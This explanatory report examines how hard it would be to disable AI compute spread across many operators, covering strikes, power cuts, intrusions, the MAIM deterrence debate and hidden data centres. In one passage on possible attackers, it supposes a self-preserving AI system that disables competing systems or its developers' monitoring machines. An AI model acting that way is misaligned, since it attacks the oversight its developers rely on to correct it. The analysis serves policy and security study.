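# How hard it is to attack AI computing spread across different hardware and organisations

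## What AI computing infrastructure is and how it can be attacked

AI computing infrastructure, or AI compute, consists of the specialised chips on which companies and governments train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house the chips. It has many owners in many countries, and its hardware varies. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres during their wars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Those strikes made it a practical question how much AI compute an attacker could disable, and for how long.

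Worldwide spending on AI is running at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the industry's computing capacity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports the 2026 investment plans of five companies: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. The total of as much as $828 billion is only a rough guide to AI spending, because it includes everything these companies build, such as Amazon's warehouses, and excludes all other investors, including everyone in China.

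AI computing sites are also commonly measured by their electric power. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, can together draw 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Computing equipment accounts for 15.7 of the 20.4 gigawatts. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, supplies 1,246 megawatts to its computers. The largest in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

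### From the chip to the national total

The basic unit of AI computing infrastructure is the accelerator, a chip built for the repetitive arithmetic that AI requires. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses published specifications, so real performance can differ. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of them were running by then,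 assuming a chip takes three months to get from sale to operation. If it takes six, the figure falls to 12 million.

Operators, the organisations that run data centres and control the machines in them, mount accelerators in cabinets about the size of a fridge. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of how states compete over AI, treats the cabinet as the smallest unit because its dimensions stay fixed while the chips, electricity and cooling inside it change. Cabinets fill data centres, and data centres add up to a national total. Two levels in between also matter to an attacker. A cluster is many accelerators joined by links fast enough to let them work on one task. A fleet is everything that one operator controls.

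AI developers often run their models on machines operated by other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. One developer's work can therefore be spread across several operators' fleets, which may also run the work of rival developers. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

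All of this depends on outside supplies, and can go without some of them for much longer than others. Electricity is the most urgent. A data centre draws it from the grid or an on-site power plant, and keeps backup generators, usually diesel, for outages. Cooling is almost as urgent, because without it densely packed accelerators overheat within minutes and shut down. In a modern site, a liquid absorbs heat from the cabinets through metal plates and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that less than half of a site's electricity reaches the chips and that cooling uses a significant share of the rest.

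A data centre that loses its outside network links can no longer serve users, but a training run with its data on the premises can carry on. Losing software updates matters over weeks and months, because the machines run on operating systems, drivers and firmware (the software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware), which their makers keep correcting. A lack of replacement chips matters over years, since an accelerator generally lasts for several.

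Clancy and Naugle add skilled staff to the list. In their model, the inputs cannot substitute for one another, so a country with plenty of accelerators stops growing once electricity or water runs short. An adversary could therefore gain most by attacking whatever is already scarcest. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because the model is qualitative and Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned it into a numerical simulation.

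### Training, inference and checkpoints

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations, spread over hundreds of thousands of GPUs, while a single reply takes roughly 10^14. One training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

They also differ in how much the parts of the work depend on one another. User requests are independent, so an operator can keep copies of a model in several places and send each request to any copy with spare capacity. In ordinary training, the accelerators must keep combining their results, and a fault in a small part of the cluster can halt the whole run. Faults are common enough at this scale that engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other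 data needed to resume from that point.

Losing servers that answer users has immediate and public effects, but the disruption is partial. Replies slow down, some customers lose service, and traffic moves to other sites if they have spare capacity. The loss of a training cluster may go unnoticed outside the company. The damage depends mainly on where the developer keeps its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If a recent checkpoint survives elsewhere, the developer loses perhaps hours of work, but finding another large enough cluster may take far longer. If the only copy is destroyed, training has to start again. A finished model is also a file, so it survives the loss of the machines if someone has a copy elsewhere.

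The distinction between the two kinds of target is blurry. Developers use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned attempts as on the final training run, so an attacker who waits for that run misses most of the research. Much of the hardware can also both train models and serve users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. A developer in that position could give up some revenue and replace a lost training cluster with machines that had been serving customers, provided the links between those machines were fast enough.

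### Four kinds of attack

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that data centres are vulnerable to physical strikes because they are large and cannot move, which makes them hard to defend, and take a great deal of money and labour to build, which makes them hard to replace. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion: $26 billion for servers and network gear, and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. An explosion can ruin servers without reaching them. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the fire suppression systems caused water damage on top of the structural damage and loss of power. But each site needs its own strike, so attacking twice as many sites takes roughly twice the effort, and the first strike gives the other sites warning.

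Cutting power or cooling stops the machines but usually leaves the chips, which are the most expensive part, undamaged. Work can resume once power and cooling are restored, and how long that takes depends on what has to be repaired. An attacker might target the site's own equipment or the grid that feeds it, and a regional blackout could idle several operators at once. Sites with their own power plants can keep running through a grid failure, but they depend on fuel.

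In an intrusion, the attacker gains control of software and uses it to disable machines or corrupt their work. Corrupted work may be harder to notice than disabled machines, since a developer whose model turns out worse than expected could blame its own methods for months before suspecting sabotage. Intrusion can also scale better than bombing, because a single fault in shared firmware or management software could in principle take down every site that runs it, however far apart the sites are. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems that were thought to be independent. If the sites have little in common, the intruder has to start afresh at each, and the advantage over bombing shrinks.

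The last kind of attack targets the supply of chips rather than existing data centres. An attacker could impose a blockade, destroy a factory or introduce defects into the chips. Export controls pursue a similar end by legal means. Accelerators already in use would keep running, but the world would lose some or all of the growth in computing capacity, which is large at present rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a complete halt to deliveries that year would have left the world with about a third of the compute it had by the end of the year. China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

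A serious campaign would probably combine several of these. Destroying accelerators matters much more when the owner cannot buy new ones. For example, the Yandex data centres that Ukraine struck in October 2026 held Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace because of sanctions.

### Who might attack, and to what end

Rival states have the widest choice of ways to attack. Clancy and Naugle list cyber operations, economic coercion and diplomacy alongside direct force. They stress that the competition is symmetrical, with each side weighing which of the other's resources to degrade. A state that attacks a rival's data centres therefore risks retaliation against its own. This risk is the basis for the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

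A non-state group, whether terrorists, criminals or militant opponents of AI, has fewer resources than a state but also less to lose, because it has no data centres that anyone could strike in return. It can more realistically target one building or company than a whole country, unless it finds a fault that many sites share.

The third candidate is an AI system acting outside its instructions. It would have to work through software, or through people and machines it could direct. Because it runs on the infrastructure it would be attacking, destroying all of it would also destroy the attacker. A system that sought to preserve itself would therefore have reason to be selective, for instance by disabling competing systems or the machines its developers use to monitor it.

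What an attack must achieve depends on its aim. Success is usually measured by coverage, the share of the targeted compute that the attack disables. Destroying a given number of data centres can be more than enough for one aim and useless for another.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. An attacker trying to stop one leading project like this would therefore have to reach at most about 15% of the world total. Keeping the project stopped would be harder, because the remaining compute would still be there and much of it is for rent. Capacity can also change hands quickly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI had built for its own models.

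To stop a country's AI computing, an attacker needs to disable most of the AI compute on its territory. Of all the AI compute delivered since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so the attacker would have to disable about seven times as much in the United States as in China. Neither share includes compute that the country's companies rent abroad, which an attack on its territory would not affect.

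Stopping all AI development is much harder, because disabling most of the world's AI chips would not be enough. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, an attack that disabled 90% of them would have left 1.6 million. That is nearly as much as OpenAI had at the time, and OpenAI was probably the best-equipped developer in the world. An attack that disabled 99% would have left 160,000, more than the 103,000 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The surviving chips would be scattered among many owners with other plans for them, and a government might have to seize and connect them before they could be used for one project.

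### Three questions

Whether an attacker can achieve any of these aims depends on how much of the compute they can reach, given that it is spread over many sites, owners and types of hardware. It also depends on whether defenders can stop an attack once it has begun, for instance by disconnecting machines or cutting their power, and on how long the damage lasts.

An attack that disables less compute can do as much damage if the compute stays unavailable for longer. Idling nine tenths of the world's AI compute for a week loses about as much computing time as destroying a third of it, if that third takes nineteen days to replace. If replacement takes a year, the loss is almost twenty times greater. Lost computing time is still an imperfect measure of damage, since the stock of compute is growing and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. A better measure is the setback,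 meaning how long the attack delays the arrival of a given level of compute or a given capability.

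## The case that AI compute is easy to cripple

The most widely debated version of this case is the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can already sabotage any single AI project that frightens them enough, and that the threat of sabotage can discourage a race for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They say they are describing the position states are in, not advocating attacks. They do not claim that anyone could disable all AI compute, and they distance themselves from others' suggestion that an advanced AI could be used to destroy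 every GPU in the world.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. For example, a developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival state would have reason to fear the result, because the leading state could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rival would disable the project before it finished.

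### Why sabotage looks easier than defence

A defender has to stop spies, insiders, hackers and missiles for as long as the project runs, because an attacker needs only one of them to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues see no way at present to protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, so a determined defender would have to bury it. They expect this to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and to push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling would be harder, and later expansion would be prohibitively difficult. A rival could still use insiders or hackers, or sabotage the site during its years of construction.

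Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports milder figures from Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers. Hall says building underground costs about twice as much as building above ground and takes more than three years instead of one and a half to three. On Epoch AI's cost estimates, doubling the price of the building, land and utility works would raise the total cost by only about a third. Hall has an interest in making bunkers look affordable, and most of his clients want something smaller than a city block, so his figures may not carry over to the largest AI sites. Still, they suggest that cost alone would not stop a rich state, though delay might. At the 2025 rate of growth, the world's compute would triple during each extra year a developer waited for its bunker.

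In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add two weaknesses that physical fortification would not fix. They describe security at most AI developers as lax, which leaves their information open to well-resourced states. They also consider the supply chain for the best AI chips so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could work on all of these problems, but that would divert effort from competing with its rivals.

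### Large, fixed and integrated

Connor Martin, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, also sees the size and fixed location of data centres as weaknesses, and adds a third, the integration of their systems. An ordinary data centre covers about 100,000 square feet, but sites for the most advanced AI can be far larger. The original plan for the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi covered ten square miles. Nobody can move such a site out of danger, whereas the United States moved B-1 bombers out of Britain in October 2026.

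An attacker can also find AI compute. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that data centres are costly to conceal. Clancy and Naugle think it plausible that states will come to target the main clusters of data centres that train and run military AI, and compare this to the Cold War, when each side kept lists of the other's aircraft, airfields and missile silos.

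The parts of a data centre depend on one another, so losing power distribution or cooling stops the whole site. Mint's *Decoded*, a summary of Martin's argument, explains that repairs can take a long time if replacement parts are scarce. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* adds local water supplies and data links to the list of targets.

Data centre owners have mostly prepared for attacks on the ground. According to Mint, existing physical security standards focus on intruders and include little on attacks from the air. A security consultant told Jones that protection against missiles had not been the top priority, although data centres have long guarded against car bombs and smuggled explosives.

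Replacing a destroyed site takes materials as well as money. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) estimates that building a 100-megawatt AI data centre from nothing takes about 2,700 tons of copper, 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel. A strike that only disables the cooling would leave nearly all of this in place. Martin's argument is about how vulnerable each data centre is, but a country may have dozens, and none of this evidence establishes how many an attacker could hit.

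### From espionage to open hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from the least provocative to the most:

1. Espionage against the developer's staff, communications and premises.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing the model, quietly degrading its training or making GPUs fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and deletion of code.
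4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect states to start with mild measures, and they think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether they are enough before trying harsher ones.

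Large-scale attacks on many data centres appear only on the top rung of the paper's escalation ladder. The attacks on every lower rung target one project and the sites and power plants that serve it. On this ladder, an attack meant to disable most of a country's AI compute would therefore count as the start of a wider conflict.

### Why hitting the leader may be enough

A state that fears a single AI project does not need to hit most of the world's AI compute. This is also the best answer to critics who say that compute is too dispersed to cripple, because it is spread over so many sites, operators and types of hardware that any attack would miss most of it. An attacker who wanted only to stop OpenAI at the end of 2025 could have ignored about 85% of the world's operational AI compute.

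Single sites have also become very large. One Amazon site serving Anthropic runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). If that count is comparable with Epoch AI's, three to five sites of this size could have held all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Mint notes that smaller facilities close to users can take over some work from central data centres but cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced models.

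The attack may not have to cause a long delay either, because a delay as long as the leader's head start would erase it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI capability, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. They meant this as a reason to doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, but it also means that a setback of months might be enough for an attacker, at least until a recursion begins to widen the gap. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays the other side by six months. He describes compute as "very centralized" at present and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

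This argument is strong if there is one leading project and the attacker knows where it operates, but neither is certain. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several companies are already running projects aimed at superintelligence. If two or three of them in the same country have made similar progress, stopping the leader puts the next one ahead, so the attacker has to reach them all. A project may also rent compute from several operators, use hidden sites, or take over surviving compute that had been used for something else.

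The recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter poses a further difficulty. Thousands of AI researchers working in parallel are copies of a finished model, so running them is inference, which is easier to spread across sites than training. Their experiments might still need large clusters. But destroying the biggest training cluster would not necessarily stop the AI researchers, and the developer might keep much of the speed-up that had alarmed its rivals.

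### Keeping the threat credible

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect large AI data centres to stay vulnerable without deliberate effort, so they want states to agree not to fortify them. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Each feared that a country able to block the other's missiles might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar danger in fortified data centres, and warn that even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

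They ask for several other things:

- States should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the opening of a war.
- They should build large AI data centres far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people, which makes it less likely to start a war and makes the threat easier to believe.
- They should prepare more ways of disrupting AI projects by cyberattack, so that they do not have to choose between missiles and doing nothing.
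- They should open data centres to inspection, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service and leave the second alone.
- They should stop the smuggling of AI chips, because a threat of this kind works only against governments that respond to threats.

Inspections could expose an operator's secrets. The paper suggests that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the operator was keeping its commitments, though it calls this idea speculative. It also mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together. These measures are not meant to last for decades. The hope is that the standoff will hold until states can verify one another's behaviour and develop superintelligence slowly, under shared supervision.

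Spreading a project across many sites would undermine the scheme almost as much as fortifying them. A rival could still strike both sites if a developer used two, but with fifty it would have to attack many data centres at once, which is the top rung of the ladder. Many of those sites would probably be serving ordinary customers too. The threat would be much harder to carry out and correspondingly less credible.

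Hardening AI projects against some attacks but not others could be worse than hardening them fully or not at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers projects that are very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage but still exposed to missiles. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of a missile strike, with a risk of nuclear escalation, because the milder options would be gone. The paper also predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing AI, so the vulnerability may disappear even if nobody tries to remove it.

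Other advisers are already telling governments to do the opposite of what MAIM requires. War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* recommends spreading data and computing across countries and types of infrastructure so that an attacker has more to find and hit. Its author leads Microsoft's defence policy work in Asia and acknowledges that the company would benefit, but the advice would suit any owner of a threatened building. According to Delaney, someone who wants MAIM to work should favour remote sites and avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity, while someone who wants the United States to win the race should favour hardened data centres, distributed training and a firm promise of retaliation. The two camps disagree about what states should do, but both assume that hardening and distributed training would make AI compute harder to cripple. AI compute is vulnerable now because of how companies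 have chosen to build it, and they could choose differently.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Some of MAIM's sharpest critics would like something similar to succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in 2023 for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose signatories would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, finds that MAIM, as proposed, has difficulty meeting seven conditions drawn from the study of deterrence.

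| Condition | What it mainly depends on | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing a red line | How AI capabilities develop | Doubtful, because capabilities advance broadly and in small steps |
| The threatening state can monitor the red line | Espionage and inspection | Doubtful, because even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do |
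| It can communicate the red line clearly | Communication | Weak, because the line is imprecise |
| It is credibly able to carry out the threat | Physical and technical reach | Weak, because sabotage would probably only cause delay |
| It is credibly willing to do so | Will | Doubtful for open attacks |
| The threatened cost exceeds the rival's expected gain | Reach, or punishment by other means | Doubtful, because the prize is so large |
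| The rival responds to costs and benefits | The rival's leaders | Uncertain, since fear could produce caution or recklessness |

Only the fourth condition depends entirely on reach. MIRI doubts that an attacker would have enough, because developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and an attack is unlikely to reach all of the varied hardware run by many operators. The sixth condition depends on reach if the threat is to make the project fail (deterrence by denial). MIRI objects that a delay will not deter a government that believes it is competing for permanent dominance. The threatening state would then have to rely on deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to hurt the rival in some other way, such as by attacking targets unrelated to AI. MIRI considers that far more likely to escalate out of control.

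A state that could not disrupt any data centre could still threaten to punish another with sanctions or war. So MAIM might restrain governments even if AI compute were very hard to cripple, and a government backing down would not show that its data centres were easy targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the doubts about denial in replying to Abecassis and to Iskander Rehman, a RAND political scientist who argued, with colleagues, that a state gains little by giving in, since halting its programme leaves it about as badly off as having it sabotaged. They argue that MAIM can be useful even if it never stops a determined rival. The rival would have to divert resources from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions. This is a reasonable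 defence of MAIM as a policy, but as a claim about vulnerability it is much weaker than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which says that a state bidding for dominance should assume rivals will disable its project before it is nearly complete.

The argument over red lines is partly about speed. MIRI warns that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Both claims are forecasts. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer, that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into formal verification, works only if spies can see enough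 at the start.

They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has yet taken the grid down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends being similarly vague in public while having detailed, largely classified plans. It treats the lack of an American deterrence strategy for AI as a significant gap. But the strategy it recommends would deter other countries from sabotaging American AI, which, if it worked, would weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

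There is little evidence that states are willing to sabotage a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to routinely spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them, and they expect open sabotage to become more acceptable as governments grasp the stakes. MIRI asks why no state has yet gone beyond export controls and threatened or sabotaged a rival to hold back its AI. The strikes of 2026 do not settle whether a state would start a conflict for this reason, because they took place in wars that had already begun. Starting one with a nuclear power to slow its AI research would be a much larger step. Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for attacks on its own data centres, and the Modern War Institute interprets Iran's strikes as a way to punish American companies and threaten more attacks.

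Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence effective, such as a clear event to respond to and reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that the attacker acts before the rival finishes its AI project, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who was responsible.

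Delaney estimates the probability of each step, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out attacks causing at least six months' delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these put the chance of all three at about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the second figure combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do enough damage, so it is not an estimate of how vulnerable the data centres are.

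MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and forbidding advanced AI development altogether. Factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than a model's capabilities, and stopping them early would leave less compute to fall back on. But this would also delay or prevent other benefits of advanced AI, some of which Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to keep.

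## The case that no attacker can reach all of it

The opposing case starts from the number of separate owners. A state may be able to disable any one data centre, or even everything one company runs. To disable all AI compute, it would have to succeed repeatedly against operators with different equipment, before the later targets learned from the earlier attacks. MIRI raised this doubt about MAIM, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions about different attackers, including governments trying to stop an AI that has escaped human control.

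### Why each operator is a separate problem

One operator may run Nvidia GPUs, another Google's TPUs and a third Huawei's Ascend chips, each with its own firmware and drivers. Operators also use different network layouts and management software. They employ different people, so an insider at one company has no access to another's sites, and they answer to different governments, which protect them in different ways. An intruder who has learned to disable one operator's machines has to repeat much of that work for the next. Many operators buy from the same suppliers, though, and the more they have in common, the less work the intruder has to repeat.

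The number of targets also depends on the means of attack. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single AI data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and stand close together, usually within ten kilometres. A missile campaign has to hit each of these sites separately, while an intruder may be able to treat one operator's whole fleet as a single target. For someone attacking the electricity supply, each area served by a grid is one target. The same compute can therefore be hundreds of targets for one attacker and a few dozen for another.

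Preparing an attack takes time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI researchers, warns that governments are slow and may not develop the sabotage methods they need quickly enough. It leaves open whether they could sabotage a rival repeatedly. Operators also keep replacing their equipment, so some of what an attacker learns will be out of date before they can use it.

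Each new target also adds to the attacker's risk of getting caught. If preparing an attack on one operator carries a 5% risk of exposing the whole campaign, the risk of exposure before the attack begins is 40% with ten operators and 92% with fifty. The 5% is invented, but any risk that repeats with each target adds up this way.

### The arithmetic of coverage

To put numbers on the argument, divide the compute into groups that the attacker has to disable separately. Group i holds a share sᵢ of the total, and the attacker has a probability pᵢ of disabling it. Expected coverage is the share that the attacker would disable on average over many attempts:

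expected coverage = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

The chance of complete coverage is a different quantity. If the groups are independent, so that the result against one does not change the odds against another, it is the product of the probabilities:

chance of complete coverage = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A small, well-protected group hardly affects the sum, but the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If the attacker has only a 5% chance of succeeding against one operator, the chance of reaching all the world's compute is at most 5%, even if that operator owns only a thousandth of it.

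If computing power is split equally among ten groups and an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each, the attacker will disable 80% of it on average but has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of disabling all of it. To have an even chance of disabling all ten groups, the attacker would need a 93% chance against each. If the same computing power were split equally among fifty groups, the attacker would still disable 80% of it on average, but the chance of disabling all of it would fall to about one in 70,000.

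All of this assumes that the groups fail independently. If there is instead a 30% chance of a common-mode failure across all ten groups, and the attacker otherwise faces the same odds as before, the chance of reaching all ten is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107, or about 38%.

| Groups disabled, out of ten | If the groups are independent | With a 30% chance of one cause that disables all |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 11% | 38% |
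| At least nine | 38% | 56% |
| At least eight | 68% | 77% |
| At least six | 97% | 98% |

The common cause more than triples the chance of total success, but an attacker who needs only six groups gains almost nothing from it. Expected coverage rises only from 80% to 86%. Some of the increase in the chance of total success comes from the attacker being stronger, because each group is now 86% likely to fail. But if we lower the odds of each group failing separately until its overall risk is 80% again, the chance of losing all ten is still about 32%.

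With many groups, the chance of losing everything is almost equal to the chance of a common cause. In the example with fifty groups, separate attacks add almost nothing, so a 30% chance of a common cause means a 30% chance of losing everything, and a 1% chance means 1%. We cannot work out which figure is closer to the truth by counting operators. The claim that no attacker can reach all AI compute therefore depends on it being very unlikely that a single fault or event affects every operator at once.

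A common cause of failure can also be political. A government can order every operator on its territory to shut down, whatever chips they use. Clancy and Naugle point out that a hostile state could also inflame existing public resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that supply them. This might delay construction for many companies at once, but it would not shut down machines that are already running.

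### How the first attack warns other operators

The attacks' chances of success can also depend on each other in ways that help the defenders. After the first attack, the operator that was hit can tell other operators what happened. Those operators can then look for the same intruder in their own systems, restrict access, disconnect machines and copy their checkpoints to safer places. Governments can put air defences on alert.

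Suppose the attacker targets the ten groups one after another, and each attack lowers the chance of success against the next group by a tenth, from 80% to 72%, then 65% and so on. Expected coverage falls from 80% to 52%, and the chance of disabling all ten falls from 11% to about 0.1%.

An attacker can avoid this by hitting every target at once, but it then has to keep every preparation secret until the slowest is ready, which gives defenders longer to find one. The attacker also cannot rehearse on real targets without revealing its method, so it would be trying much of its plan for the first time during the attack.

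Warning helps only if the other operators recognise the attack and have time to react. Sabotage that resembles ordinary hardware faults might not alarm anyone for months, and a software attack that takes minutes could be over before people respond. A missile strike is unmistakable, but a warned operator can move only its data and some of its work, not its building. Warning therefore helps most against a series of intrusions that takes days or weeks.

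### Sites that the attacker cannot find

An attacker cannot aim at a site it does not know about, so that site's probability in the formula is zero, and so is the chance of reaching every site. Most of the research on hidden data centres comes from people designing treaties to limit AI, because inspectors, like attackers, have to find the sites. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) connect the two in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, noting that deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's compute.

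Public knowledge of where the chips are has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. It could name the owners of 15.7 million chips and attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

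The 15% is a poor guide to what an attacker would know. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, whereas a state also has spies and intercepted communications. The figure may also be out of date. The 99 sites now in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, enough for more than 15 million H100-equivalents at Koopmanschap and Barten's rough rate of one kilowatt each, although the world's stock has also grown.

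Size matters most to whether anyone can find a site. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents. The limit comes from one experiment, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. That is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, but a site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container that looks much like any other from outside.

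Power records have the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, few enough for a government to check one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the same original study, give a figure of 10,000 to 30,000 with more than 0.1 megawatts. Both counts include data centres that aren't used for AI.

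These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. The site's electricity use might not reveal it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce as much or more. The computing power that chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for three years, the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts.

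The seabed is a less promising place to hide. Teague and colleagues find that it would be feasible to power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Nobody can go into a sealed capsule to replace a faulty part, so the owner would need many spare machines and connections. Building the site would also attract attention, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and many of them cannot handle power cables. Teague and colleagues think underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, are more likely.

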